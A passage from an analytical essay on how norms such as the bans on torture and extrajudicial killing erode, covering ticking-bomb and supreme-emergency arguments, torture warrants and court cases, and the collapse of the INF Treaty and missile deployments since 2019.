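The boat strikes show the same combination. According to NBC News, the senior lawyer at the command that oversees the strikes warned in August 2025 that they could amount to extrajudicial killings, and more senior officials overruled him. Retired officers have been more outspoken. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable for Illegal Boat Strikes*, Maurer (2026), a former military lawyer, considers whom a future administration should prosecute. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urges Congress to end the strikes through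 the annual defence bill. Maurer and Bert come from professions with their own rules for dealing with smugglers, which may be why the boat strikes drew objections that drone strikes on al Qaeda did not.

Voters did not push for the boat strikes either. In a November 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 29 percent of Americans supported killing suspected traffickers without a court's involvement, and 51 percent opposed it. Kutz seems right that leaders override professionals, but they can do so even when public fear isn't driving them.

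He proposes designing institutions that keep such professionals involved when leaders decide on the use of force, much as governments shield central banks from political pressure. American military lawyers have no comparable protection. In February 2025, six months before he ordered the boat strikes, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

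## The arguments from the ticking bomb and from supreme emergency

Leaders who set aside the bans on torture and assassination said the danger was too great for the usual rules. They seldom claimed that such acts were acceptable in general. Philosophers had debated two versions of this argument long before 2001. The ticking bomb argument is about what officials may do to a captive who could help them stop an attack. The argument from supreme emergency is that leaders may break an otherwise absolute rule, such as the rule against killing civilians, when a catastrophe is close and grave enough.

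### The ticking bomb

Kim Lane Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* quotes a version from before the September 11 attacks, in which the legal scholar Charles Black imagined an atom bomb ticking somewhere in a city. Afterwards the judge Richard Posner used a terrorist with a suitcase full of smallpox virus. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Officials know that a bomb will soon explode and kill many people.
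2. They hold a man who knows where it is.
3. Torture will make him tell them in time.
4. Nothing else will.
5. Saving many lives matters more than one man's right not to be tortured.
6. Therefore officials may torture him.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them.

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2005) points out that officials rarely know as much as the ticking-bomb example assumes. In 1995 Philippine police tortured a bomb-maker for weeks and learned of a plot to blow up eleven American airliners. When they began, they had only a report of possible threats to the Pope, so stopping the airline plot cannot have been their reason for torturing him.

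Interrogators may also have the wrong man. Luban asks whether they should torture fifty prisoners at Guantánamo because one of them might know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, even though the interrogators don't know which one and the other forty-nine would have nothing to tell.

A captive who knows where the bomb is only has to hold out, or lie, until it explodes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* replies that police can check the location he gives them. They can, but checking each false address uses up some of the time left before the explosion.

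The argument needs a deadline that leaves time for torture but not for any other method, and such a deadline is hard to find. If the bomb is about to explode, there is hardly time for torture, and if the explosion is days away, police can intercept calls and look for accomplices. The Encyclopedia entry accepts that few real cases fall between the two, but it describes one that a former Australian police officer supplied. A man stole a car on a very hot day with a three-year-old asleep in the back. Police caught him with property from the car in his pockets, but he denied everything. They beat him until he told them where he had left the car, and they found the child dehydrated but alive.

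This is a better example than any nuclear bomb, because the police had good evidence of the man's guilt, had only minutes to act and could check his answer. They left the beating out of their statements to the court, so no judge could decide whether it had been necessary. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues that nobody has verified a single ticking-bomb case involving terrorism.

### May the many outweigh the one?

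Some philosophers reject the moral premise and hold that torture is wrong whatever the stakes. The Encyclopedia entry argues that this is hard to reconcile with accepting killing in self-defence, since being killed can be worse than being tortured. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but thinks the case against it cannot be absolute.

The philosopher Henry Shue had considered the comparison with killing in a 1978 article, *Torture*. He answered that a soldier in a fair fight can defend himself, whereas a torturer attacks someone who is already helpless. A defender of torture cannot assume that the captive can stop the pain by talking, because he may know nothing, and the torturer has no reliable way of telling such a captive from one who is holding out.

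Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, argues that torturing a guilty attacker can be justified much as killing him can. But killing an attacker removes the threat, while torturing a bomber only produces words that may or may not help someone else remove it.

Another objection is that an argument based only on the number of lives saved would allow police to torture the bomber's child in front of him if that were more likely to make him talk. Most defenders of torture therefore insist that the victim must be guilty, but this means that they too think some rights hold even when violating them would save many people.

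### From one act to a practice

In 1978 Shue imagined a fanatic who had hidden a nuclear device in Paris, and he could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that. But he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics", and wanted torture to stay illegal so that anyone who used it would have to justify it in court.

In *Torture in Dreamland*, Shue (2006) took a harder line, arguing that the ticking-bomb example is misleading. It gives interrogators advantages that real ones lack, such as certainty that they have the right man and that he will talk promptly. It also leaves out the organization that torture requires, with trained staff who have practised on somebody. Governments cannot keep such an organization for one emergency in a generation, so Shue concluded that in the real world they should never torture.

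Luban makes the same objection in more detail. The example presents a single desperate decision, but governments act through policies and training. Somebody has to teach interrogators how to torture, and doctors have to keep the prisoners alive. The official who decides that a case is an emergency usually doesn't inflict the pain, and the interrogator may know only that the old limits no longer apply. In Argentina's "dirty war" of the 1970s, the military began with a real deadline for making prisoners talk, because guerrilla cells scattered if a member had been missing for 48 hours. By the end, according to accounts Luban cites, young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture.

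In a later paper, *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2008) adds that the example does harm simply by making people deliberate. It turns an act they would not have considered into a puzzle with a right answer. In Kutz's terms, the norm stops working as a filter and becomes one reason among others.

None of this proves that the Australian police were wrong to beat the car thief. The Encyclopedia entry also criticizes opponents who dismiss every example as unrealistic for never saying how much weight they give to the ban. But the CIA wanted permission for a programme, which an argument about a single act cannot justify.

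### Torture warrants

The Harvard lawyer Alan Dershowitz accepted that torture would be used and wanted judges to control it. In a 2001 Los Angeles Times op-ed, published less than two months after the attacks, he raised the idea of a "torture warrant" that would let the FBI use specified kinds of non-lethal pain. He predicted that officials who believed they had a ticking-bomb case would use torture whatever the law said, and that most people would want them to. The Nation's *The Torturer's Apprentice* explains that he therefore thought a court, rather than the individual officer, should take responsibility for the decision. In *Warming up to torture*, Dershowitz suggested that a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and review the case more thoroughly afterwards.

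He also argued in HuffPost that warrants would reduce abuse, since few senior officials would sign an order they expected to become public. This is his best point, because the CIA's secrecy did make the abuse worse. But a judge with a few minutes to decide would have to rely on what the interrogators said, as the Justice Department did when the CIA misinformed it about Abu Zubaydah. Written approval also didn't deter the CIA, which had asked for it as protection against prosecution.

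The prediction that torture is inevitable is doubtful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Australian, British and American police once beat suspects routinely and now do so far less often, after reforms such as recorded interviews and outside oversight. It also compares torture warrants to a law permitting perjury in emergencies, which no one proposes even though lying in court might occasionally be the right thing to do.

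### Supreme emergency

The ticking bomb example usually involves a guilty captive. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer asked the harder question of whether a government may deliberately kill innocent people to save its country. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. A political community faces an imminent danger.
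2. The danger is of exceptional gravity, such as enslavement or extermination, and goes well beyond ordinary defeat.
3. The community can avert it only by attacking innocent people.
4. When a community's survival is at stake, its leaders may override the rights of the innocent.
5. Therefore they may attack innocent people until the danger has passed.

Walzer requires the danger to be both imminent and exceptionally grave, so an ordinary defeat does not qualify even when it is close. He also thinks the victims keep their rights, so leaders who violate those rights are guilty of a wrong even when the emergency makes it necessary. He had applied this idea of "dirty hands" to a ticking-bomb case in 1973.

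Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no major ally in Europe and no other way to attack Germany itself. Its bombers could not reliably find factories at night, and from late 1940 their crews were allowed to aim at city centres. He considered a Nazi victory an "immeasurable evil" and thought the decision to bomb civilians might have been justified at that time.

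By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, and Churchill acknowledged that there were now other ways to win. Yet in February that year the Air Ministry made the built-up areas of cities the official aiming points. Most of the German civilians killed by British bombs died after what Walzer himself considered the end of the emergency, many of them in 1943 or later. British and American aircraft destroyed the centre of Dresden in February 1945, less than three months before Germany surrendered.

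The argument is doubtful even for 1940 and 1941. Hitler had postponed his invasion of Britain in September 1940, before the first raids aimed at whole city centres, so defeat was possible but hardly imminent. The bombing was also ineffective. A 1941 government study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have hit their target had come within five miles of it. By the time its bombers could destroy cities, Britain no longer had the excuse of an emergency.

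The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised another objection in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). If a threat to a community's survival permits killing civilians, he saw no good reason to limit the permission to states. A stateless people that expects to lose its land and identity could claim it too, as could a terrorist group that said it was acting for them. Walzer could reply that most such claims are false, but a country's leaders usually decide for themselves whether it faces a supreme emergency. They do so while frightened, relying on secret information and trying to win a war, and nobody is in a position to tell them when the emergency is over.

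Other philosophers have tried to make an exception to moral prohibitions for catastrophes. In 1978 Charles Fried held that the categories of right and wrong no longer apply in extreme situations. He later wrote in *Heaven*, an essay on absolute wrongs, that he had been mistaken and that the case against torture is clearer than the case against killing.

### The "utilitarianism of fear"

In *How Norms Die*, Kutz blames the defeat of the torture ban on a change in how officials reasoned. He does not think fear alone defeated it, since there is fear in every war. Before the September 11 attacks, officials chose the best of the options their principles allowed. Afterward they considered every option, and compared the American lives it might save with the other lives it might take. Kutz calls this the utilitarianism of fear. Such reasoning permits any response to a catastrophic threat, however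 unlikely the threat is.

Let *L* be the number of deaths an attack would cause, *p* the probability that torturing a captive would prevent it, and *C* the number of deaths that would be as bad as the torture. Someone who only compares expected losses will favour torture whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If he takes the ban very seriously and considers torturing one person as bad as a hundred deaths, he will still favour torture whenever *p* is greater than 100/*L*.

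| Deaths if the attack succeeds | Chance of preventing it above which torture is favoured |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Even a weak suspicion can imply a one in 10,000 chance that torture would prevent an attack. That is the result of multiplying a 1 percent chance that a plot exists, a 10 percent chance that the captive would know about it, a 20 percent chance that he would tell the truth in time, and a 50 percent chance that nothing else would stop the attack. If the bomb could kill two million people, torture would save an expected 200 lives, so the calculation favours it. Counting torture as equal to a thousand deaths would reverse the answer, but only until someone imagined a disaster ten times larger. A ban that a fixed number of deaths can outweigh therefore cannot restrain a person who is free to imagine the threat, whether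 it is a smuggled bomb or a rival's AI.

The result depends on letting the possible loss grow without limit while the harm of torture stays the same, and on treating each decision separately. If officials tortured every captive when doing so had a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an attack, they would torture about 10,000 people for each attack they stopped. With a million lives at stake, the harm and benefit would be equal under this calculation.

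It also leaves out the disasters that torture might cause. In 2002 a Libyan prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, told interrogators in Egypt that Iraq had trained al Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. He later said he had made this up to stop the abuse. By then Colin Powell had used the claim at the United Nations to argue for invading Iraq. If remote chances of catastrophe can justify torture, the chance that torture will cause one must count too, and nobody can estimate these chances well enough to say which outweighs the other.

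Kutz adds that the officials were not strictly utilitarian, because they seemed to count only harm to Americans and to give priority to avoiding the worst case. He cites the "one percent doctrine", Vice President Dick Cheney's reported view that the government should respond to a 1 percent chance of a terrorist nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. But a rule of avoiding the worst case supports torture only if officials assume that torture will work. If it might fail, the attack could succeed even after they torture the captive, so the worst outcome with torture is at least as bad as the worst outcome without it.

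*A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* argues that an indirect form of utilitarianism can support the absolute ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights. Indirect utilitarians judge rules by their overall results and do not recalculate in each case. This helps only if officials follow the rule even when they calculate that breaking it would have better results, which they failed to do in 2002.

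### Did the ban always have a silent exception?

If the ban on torture had always had an unstated exception for very high stakes, the norm did not weaken after 2001. Kutz replies that the law and officials' training presented the ban as absolute. His reply is about how officials themselves understood the ban.

In a November 2001 poll that Kutz cites, 66 percent of Americans said they could not envision a scenario in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. Yet Dershowitz reported that when he described a ticking bomb to audiences and asked who would support non-lethal torture, nearly everyone raised a hand. His audiences were not a random sample, but the contrast suggests that many people had no exception in mind until someone described one. A defender of the silent exception would answer that these people had never needed to think about it.

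The CIA's conduct is better evidence of whether officials were applying an exception for emergencies. If they were, they should have checked that there was an emergency. Instead, the Senate Intelligence Committee found, the agency left Abu Zubaydah in isolation for 47 days without questioning him before it began to waterboard him. Officials who believed a bomb was about to explode would not have waited so long. Some may have believed in an exception, but its conditions did not limit what the agency did.

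Kutz's answer is weaker for assassination, which had no agreed definition. He argues that the attacks on Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein were presented as special cases, whereas officials openly discussed killing foreign leaders after 2002. But an official who accepts a series of special cases may already be following a rule with exceptions.

### Permission, excuse or trial

Israel tried authorizing coercive interrogation in advance. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, found that interrogators of the General Security Service had used physical pressure for years and lied about it in court. The commission thought it more honest to regulate the practice. Relying on the criminal defence of necessity, it approved "a moderate measure of physical pressure" under secret guidelines, and treated a bomb set to explode in five days the same as one set for five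 minutes. According to Luban, interrogators ended up torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. The guidelines failed to confine the practice to emergencies, though this was not a full test of Dershowitz's warrants because judges did not approve individual cases.

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the service had no legal authority to use such methods. An interrogator on trial could still plead necessity, but the government could not turn that plea into standing permission. The judges reasoned that necessity excuses one person's response to an unforeseen event, whereas guidelines tell officials what to do in events they expect. Three years later Yoo and Bybee took the step the court had rejected, offering necessity as a defence before the interrogations began.

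The ruling left a large gap, because the judges accepted that a danger could count as immediate even if the bomb would not explode for weeks, as long as it was certain to explode and nothing else could prevent it. Enforcement was also weak. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the case, reported in 2003 that the authorities passed prisoners' complaints to an agent of the security service and had found no instance of unnecessary torture.

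The European Court of Human Rights allows no exception to the ban on torture. In September 2002 a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. Police arrested him after he collected the ransom, but he would not say where the boy was. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered his officers in writing to threaten Gäfgen with pain and, if necessary, to inflict it under medical supervision. After the threat, Gäfgen led them to the boy's body. The police had the right man, a deadline and a way to check what he told them, but he had killed the boy before they arrested him.

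A German court convicted Daschner and the officer who had made the threat, but gave them only suspended fines. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which the Convention forbids even to save a life. It upheld Gäfgen's murder conviction because he had confessed again at his trial. But it found that Germany had failed to remedy the violation, partly because the fines were almost token and Daschner had later become head of another police department.

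That ruling creates a difficulty for philosophers who want to keep the ban absolute and let anyone who breaks it face trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says an official who tortures a terrorist and saves a city should lose his job and be convicted, but a court should commute his sentence to perhaps one day in prison. *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, is stricter. It proposes some prison time in every case, with leniency considered only for an official who faced a proven, immediate danger and confessed voluntarily. A light sentence recognizes that the official may have done the right thing, but if officials can count on one, it begins to work like permission. The European Court considered Daschner's punishment too light to deter others, even though he had put his order on record and tried to save a child.

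## The collapse of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good test of whether a negotiated limit on weapons can become an internalized norm, because hardly anyone thinks a missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres is wrong in itself, whereas most people would think torture wrong even if no law forbade it. The treaty banned such missiles only on land, and the United States and Russia kept similar ones on ships and aircraft. Russia violated the treaty in secret, the United States then openly withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

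### What the two sides gave up

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit most of Western Europe but not the United States. European leaders doubted that an American president would risk a Soviet strike on New York to defend Bonn. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to negotiate limits with Moscow in the meantime. Nearly three million people protested across Europe in October 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived that autumn and returned in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who called the new Pershing II missiles in West Germany "a gun to our temple", accepted a complete ban on such missiles in 1987.

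The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. A ballistic missile follows an arc, while a cruise missile flies on wings like a small aircraft. Both governments had to destroy these missiles and their launchers, and they could not produce or flight-test new ones. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side inspected the other's bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections stopped in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date.

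### How Russia hid a missile

The American director of national intelligence set out the case against Russia in November 2018. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, said that Russia had probably begun secret work on a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It then tested the missile in two ways:

- From a fixed launcher, it flew the missile well over 500 kilometres. The treaty let both sides test sea- and air-launched missiles on land if they used a fixed launcher that served only for tests, so a long flight of this kind looked like legal work on a naval missile.
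- From a mobile launcher, it flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres. This looked like legal work on a short-range army missile.

Each of the two launches seemed lawful by itself. Only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see that Russia had built a mobile, ground-launched weapon with a range the treaty banned.

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, so a short test did not make a long-range missile legal. But an observer cannot tell from one short flight how much fuel is left. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and inspections had ended in 2001. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

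Some Republicans suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet about the breach until the Senate approved another arms treaty with Russia in 2010. In *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, Christopher Ford (2025) reports that people involved in the intelligence analysis told him this was untrue and that confirming the breach had taken a long time. Ford had worked for Senate Republicans and then ran the White House office that handled the violation in 2017, so he had little reason to protect Obama's officials.

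### From complaint to withdrawal

Russian officials had complained about the treaty for years. Vladimir Putin and several generals threatened to leave it as early as 2000, according to *Saving the INF Treaty* (Mizin, 2018). By March 2005, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had sounded out US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about a Russian withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Moscow proposed ending the treaty jointly, and Washington refused. At a conference in Munich in February 2007, Putin objected that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had missiles of the kind the treaty banned, while only Russia and the United States had to do without them. That October the two governments jointly appealed to other countries to give up these missiles too, but none did.

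Anderson and Nelson (2019) write in *The INF Treaty* that the Kremlin decided to cheat after this appeal failed. The dates make that doubtful. If Coats is right, Russian engineers had started work by about the time Ivanov approached Rumsfeld, and the first test came within about a year of the appeal. It seems more likely that Moscow was already preparing to violate the treaty while it looked for a legal way out.

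| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the tests with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly declares Russia in violation |
| December 2016 | Russia begins to deploy the missile |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 4 December 2018 | Washington gives Russia 60 days to comply, and NATO's foreign ministers endorse the finding |
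| 2 February 2019 | Washington gives six months' notice, and both sides suspend their obligations |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

### Denial and counter-charges

For years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant, although Washington had given them the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved. In a November 2017 speech, Ford made public the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then admitted that the missile existed. He later said it was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, an army launcher, and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range.

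Mizin reports that at a meeting in December 2017, Russian delegates defended the disputed tests by citing the treaty's exception for fixed test launchers. That exception covers only missiles "not … to be used in a ground-based mode", so it could not apply to a missile for an army launcher. Russia also had a practical reason not to admit a violation, because under the treaty, if one launcher had fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type became illegal. If the tests had used an Iskander-M launcher, Russia would have had to destroy all its Iskander-M launchers.

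The United States did not publish its flight data, so outsiders had to trust its claim that Russia had violated the treaty. Mizin thought in early 2018 that a deliberate violation was unlikely and that Russia was probably practising brinkmanship over American missile defences. Later evidence supports the American claim. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

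Russia also accused the United States of three violations of its own. The Congressional Research Service sets out the arguments:

| American system | Russian charge | American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mk 41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania | Warships use the same launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, so on land it is a banned launcher | The land version lacks the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks |
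| Target missiles for missile defence tests | They fly as far as banned missiles | The treaty allows old rocket stages for research, and the targets have never carried weapons |
| Armed drones | They fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | They return to base for reuse, and they carry weapons but are not weapons themselves |

The charges about targets and drones were weak, but the one about Romania deserved a better answer. The treaty's text supported the American position, because it banned a launcher only if it was for ground-launched cruise missiles, and nobody had fired such a missile from an Mk 41. But Russian officials could not see the software from outside, and the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk 41 in California.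 The test shows that Russia's worry was reasonable, though it does not prove that the launchers in Romania could have done the same.

### The commission's thirteen-year gap

The treaty had set up a Special Verification Commission to settle disputes like these, and either side could call a meeting. *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* (Pifer and Meier, 2018) reports that it met in 2003 and then not again until November 2016, though the Congressional Research Service dates the last meeting before the gap to 2000. At first there was nothing to discuss, since the missiles were gone and the inspections had ended. Anderson and Nelson call this the treaty's "caretaker phase", when the two sides exchanged only a handful of routine notices each year.

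That does not explain why Washington waited more than two years after its public finding to call a meeting. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but made no progress. Pifer and Meier had practical proposals for it. Russia could show American experts the missile and explain its range, and Russian inspectors could visit the site in Romania and have a few of its 24 launch tubes opened at random.

Such visits might well have settled the dispute over what the launchers in Romania could do, but they could not have saved the treaty unless Russia was also willing to destroy the 9M729. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American negotiators refused because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it on the ground, but they could still have taken up the Romanian question.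 Earlier meetings would have had their best chance of success before December 2016, while Russia still had few missiles to give up.

### Silence in Europe

The 9M729 threatened Europe far more than the United States, yet European governments said little about it. American officials told NATO of the violation in January 2014. In *RIP INF*, Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat who had worked on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, found no sign that any European leader had raised it with Putin, in public or in private. In spring 2017 he asked a senior official of a major ally whether that country's leader would raise it with Putin the following week. The official shrugged and said no. In July 2018, paragraph 46 of a 79-paragraph statement by NATO's leaders called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment".

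Ford gives several reasons why France and Germany were reluctant to acknowledge the violation. The United States could share all its intelligence with Britain but not with France or Germany, and the French hinted that they might agree about the violation if Washington let them into its closest intelligence-sharing group. Both governments distrusted Trump and did not want to hand a victory to American opponents of arms control. The Germans especially seemed more comfortable ignoring the breach than admitting that the treaty had failed. Anderson and Nelson add that Europeans saw the missile as a legal problem more than a military threat. In the 1970s, the SS-20 had alarmed them so much that they asked for American missiles.

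NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation only in December 2018, six weeks after Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Berlin, Rome and Paris criticized his decision much faster than they had criticized Russia's missile. They evidently cared more about having a treaty than about whether Russia obeyed it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann warn that a norm is in danger when people stop calling a violation a violation. Several of the governments this treaty protected had never called Russia's missile a violation before the joint declaration.

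American pressure was also weak. Pifer points out that most of the Obama administration's military responses were steps the Pentagon would have taken anyway, so they gave Russia no reason to change course. Trump admitted he had never discussed the violation with Putin.

### China's missiles

When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles in the range it banned, some designed to sink aircraft carriers. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called the treaty "problematic" because it kept the United States from matching China's missiles. In *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, the Russian scholar Chekov (2024) concludes that China was the main reason for the withdrawal and that the 9M729 was only the official reason. He notes that John Bolton, Trump's national security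 adviser, said the decision could change only if Russia and China both gave up such missiles.

Chekov's own evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in March 2017 that the military could meet all its needs within the treaty by using missiles on ships and aircraft. Land-based missiles on American islands such as Guam would barely reach the Chinese coast, so the United States would have to persuade Asian allies to host them. China's arsenal had also been growing for years without prompting Washington to withdraw. Russia's breach made it hard to defend staying in a treaty that China's missiles gave Washington a reason to leave. Even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729, the treaty would still have bound the United States but not China, which weakened the case for repairing it. Bolton, who had long disliked the treaty,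 became national security adviser in April 2018, and the withdrawal followed six months later.

### A norm or a bargain?

Some evidence suggests that officials had internalized the treaty. Russia hid its breach and kept praising the agreement, though it could have left lawfully on six months' notice. As late as December 2017, its delegates joined the Americans in affirming the treaty's importance. Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that Russia had held back from deploying the missile because deployment would confirm to the world that it was cheating. When the Trump administration approved research on an American missile in 2017, the White House ordered the Pentagon not to do anything the treaty forbade.

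Concealment is weaker evidence here than it was in the CIA's case. The CIA hid its prisons because exposure would have brought disgrace and perhaps prosecution, and it gained nothing from other countries' compliance with the torture ban. Russia, however, gained a great deal from American compliance with the INF Treaty. Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it quietly built a missile force. A state with that aim has good reason to hide its violations and to praise the treaty for as long as the other side complies. Praising the treaty also let Moscow blame Washington for its end, as Pifer complained. If shame did delay the deployment, the delay was short, since Russia deployed the missile a year after Gottemoeller's testimony.

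American compliance with the INF Treaty is weaker evidence of an internalized norm than it seems, because for most of the treaty's life the American military did not want the missiles the treaty banned. Kutz describes a would-be drunk driver who obeys the rule because his host has run out of alcohol, and the United States was in a similar position. It had put its missiles in Europe mainly to reassure its allies. Anderson and Nelson quote a Pentagon official who took part in the planning and recalled that nobody ever discussed what the missiles would hit beyond "Soviet territory". When some commanders began to want such missiles because of China, they soon began to call the treaty a problem.

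The treaty did have norm carriers in Washington. State Department officials pressed Russia to comply, and Pentagon staff checked new weapons against the treaty's terms. In late 2018 several Democratic senators tried to block money for new missiles. But most of these people were defending the more general norm that governments should keep their agreements, which a lawful withdrawal does not violate. Military lawyers could object to torture whatever the president decided, but treaty lawyers had much less to object to once Trump had given notice under the withdrawal clause.

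The treaty had fewer defenders in Moscow. The Russian military and arms industry had resented it from the start, largely because Gorbachev had agreed to scrap the Oka, a new missile with a declared range of only 400 kilometres. Even Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, who generally supported the treaty, condemned that concession. In June 2013 Putin told arms industry representatives that giving up the missiles had been "questionable at best". According to Pifer and Meier, Russians who still favoured the treaty worried about an arms race and new American weapons in Europe. Those were sensible reasons to keep the treaty, but only for as long as it served Russia's interests.

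The treaty is better read as a bargain, protected by the ordinary norm of keeping one's word. Officials in Washington and Moscow lived without the banned missiles for a decade or more and got used to it, but few came to think the missiles were wrong. The protesters of 1983 did think so, but most stopped protesting once the missiles left Europe.

### Missiles since 2019

After the treaty ended, Putin announced that Russia would not deploy land-based missiles of this range unless the United States did. Western governments gave this moratorium little weight because they said Russia had already deployed several battalions of them. In October 2020 Moscow made a fuller offer that included the 9M729. Two Russian arms control experts, Pavel Podvig and Andrey Baklitskiy, told The Moscow Times in *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?* that Washington should have taken up the offer, at least as a way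 to start talks. Podvig thought serious talks might even have averted the war in Ukraine, though it is hard to believe that talks about missiles could have done that. Still, the offer was worth testing because it covered the missile Russia had lied about.

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called the strike a combat test and said the warhead was not nuclear, according to *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, a page from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry ended the moratorium, citing American missile activity in Denmark, the Philippines and Australia. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms negotiator, said the announcement was unnecessary because the Oreshnik strike had already made everything clear. That December President Volodymyr Zelensky said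 Russia had almost finished moving Oreshniks to Belarus.

The United States has been developing several land-based missiles that the treaty would have banned. In April 2024, the US Army sent a launcher called Typhon, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. It took another to Japan in September 2025. Typhon is derived from the Mk 41, the launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. Defense Daily's *Army Long-Range Fires Unit Based in Europe Fires Tomahawk From Typhon* reports that an American unit stationed in Europe has fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon for the first time.

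The American presence in Europe has so far been brief. In 2024 Washington announced that it would begin occasional deployments to Germany in 2026. Around the start of September 2026 American forces flew a related launcher, the Mk 70, into Norway during an exercise with British and Norwegian troops (Kommersant's *НАТО обрастает американскими комплексами*, 2026). A Norwegian military spokesman said that it stayed only a couple of hours and that the purpose was to show how quickly the Americans could deploy one (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*). A Tomahawk fired from Norway could reach Moscow. The Russian foreign ministry said that such deployments would destroy the basis for talks on strategic weapons (Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites*, 2026). It also warned that the launch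 sites and command centres would become targets in a war (The Jerusalem Post's *Russia warns US over missile system deployment in Norway*).

European governments are now building their own missiles, most of which are due from 2027 onward, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026). NATO's restraint on land-based nuclear missiles has outlasted the treaty. In 2019 NATO said it had no intention of putting new ones in Europe, and every land-based missile the United States has announced since then is conventional. The INF Treaty had banned both nuclear and conventional missiles, so this restraint probably owes more to the older fear of nuclear weapons than to the treaty.

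According to Moskva 24's *FT* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that European governments might return to talks with Russia about not deploying missiles. Conditions would be closer to those of 1979 than of 2014, since both sides again have missiles to trade. Ford thinks arms control works through such trades, and that Moscow negotiated seriously in the 1980s only because NATO had deployed its own missiles. Pifer and Meier were more doubtful in 2018, pointing out that relations between Moscow and Washington had been improving when Gorbachev signed the treaty and were by then getting worse.

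## Withdrawal and emergency clauses, and the landmine treaty exits

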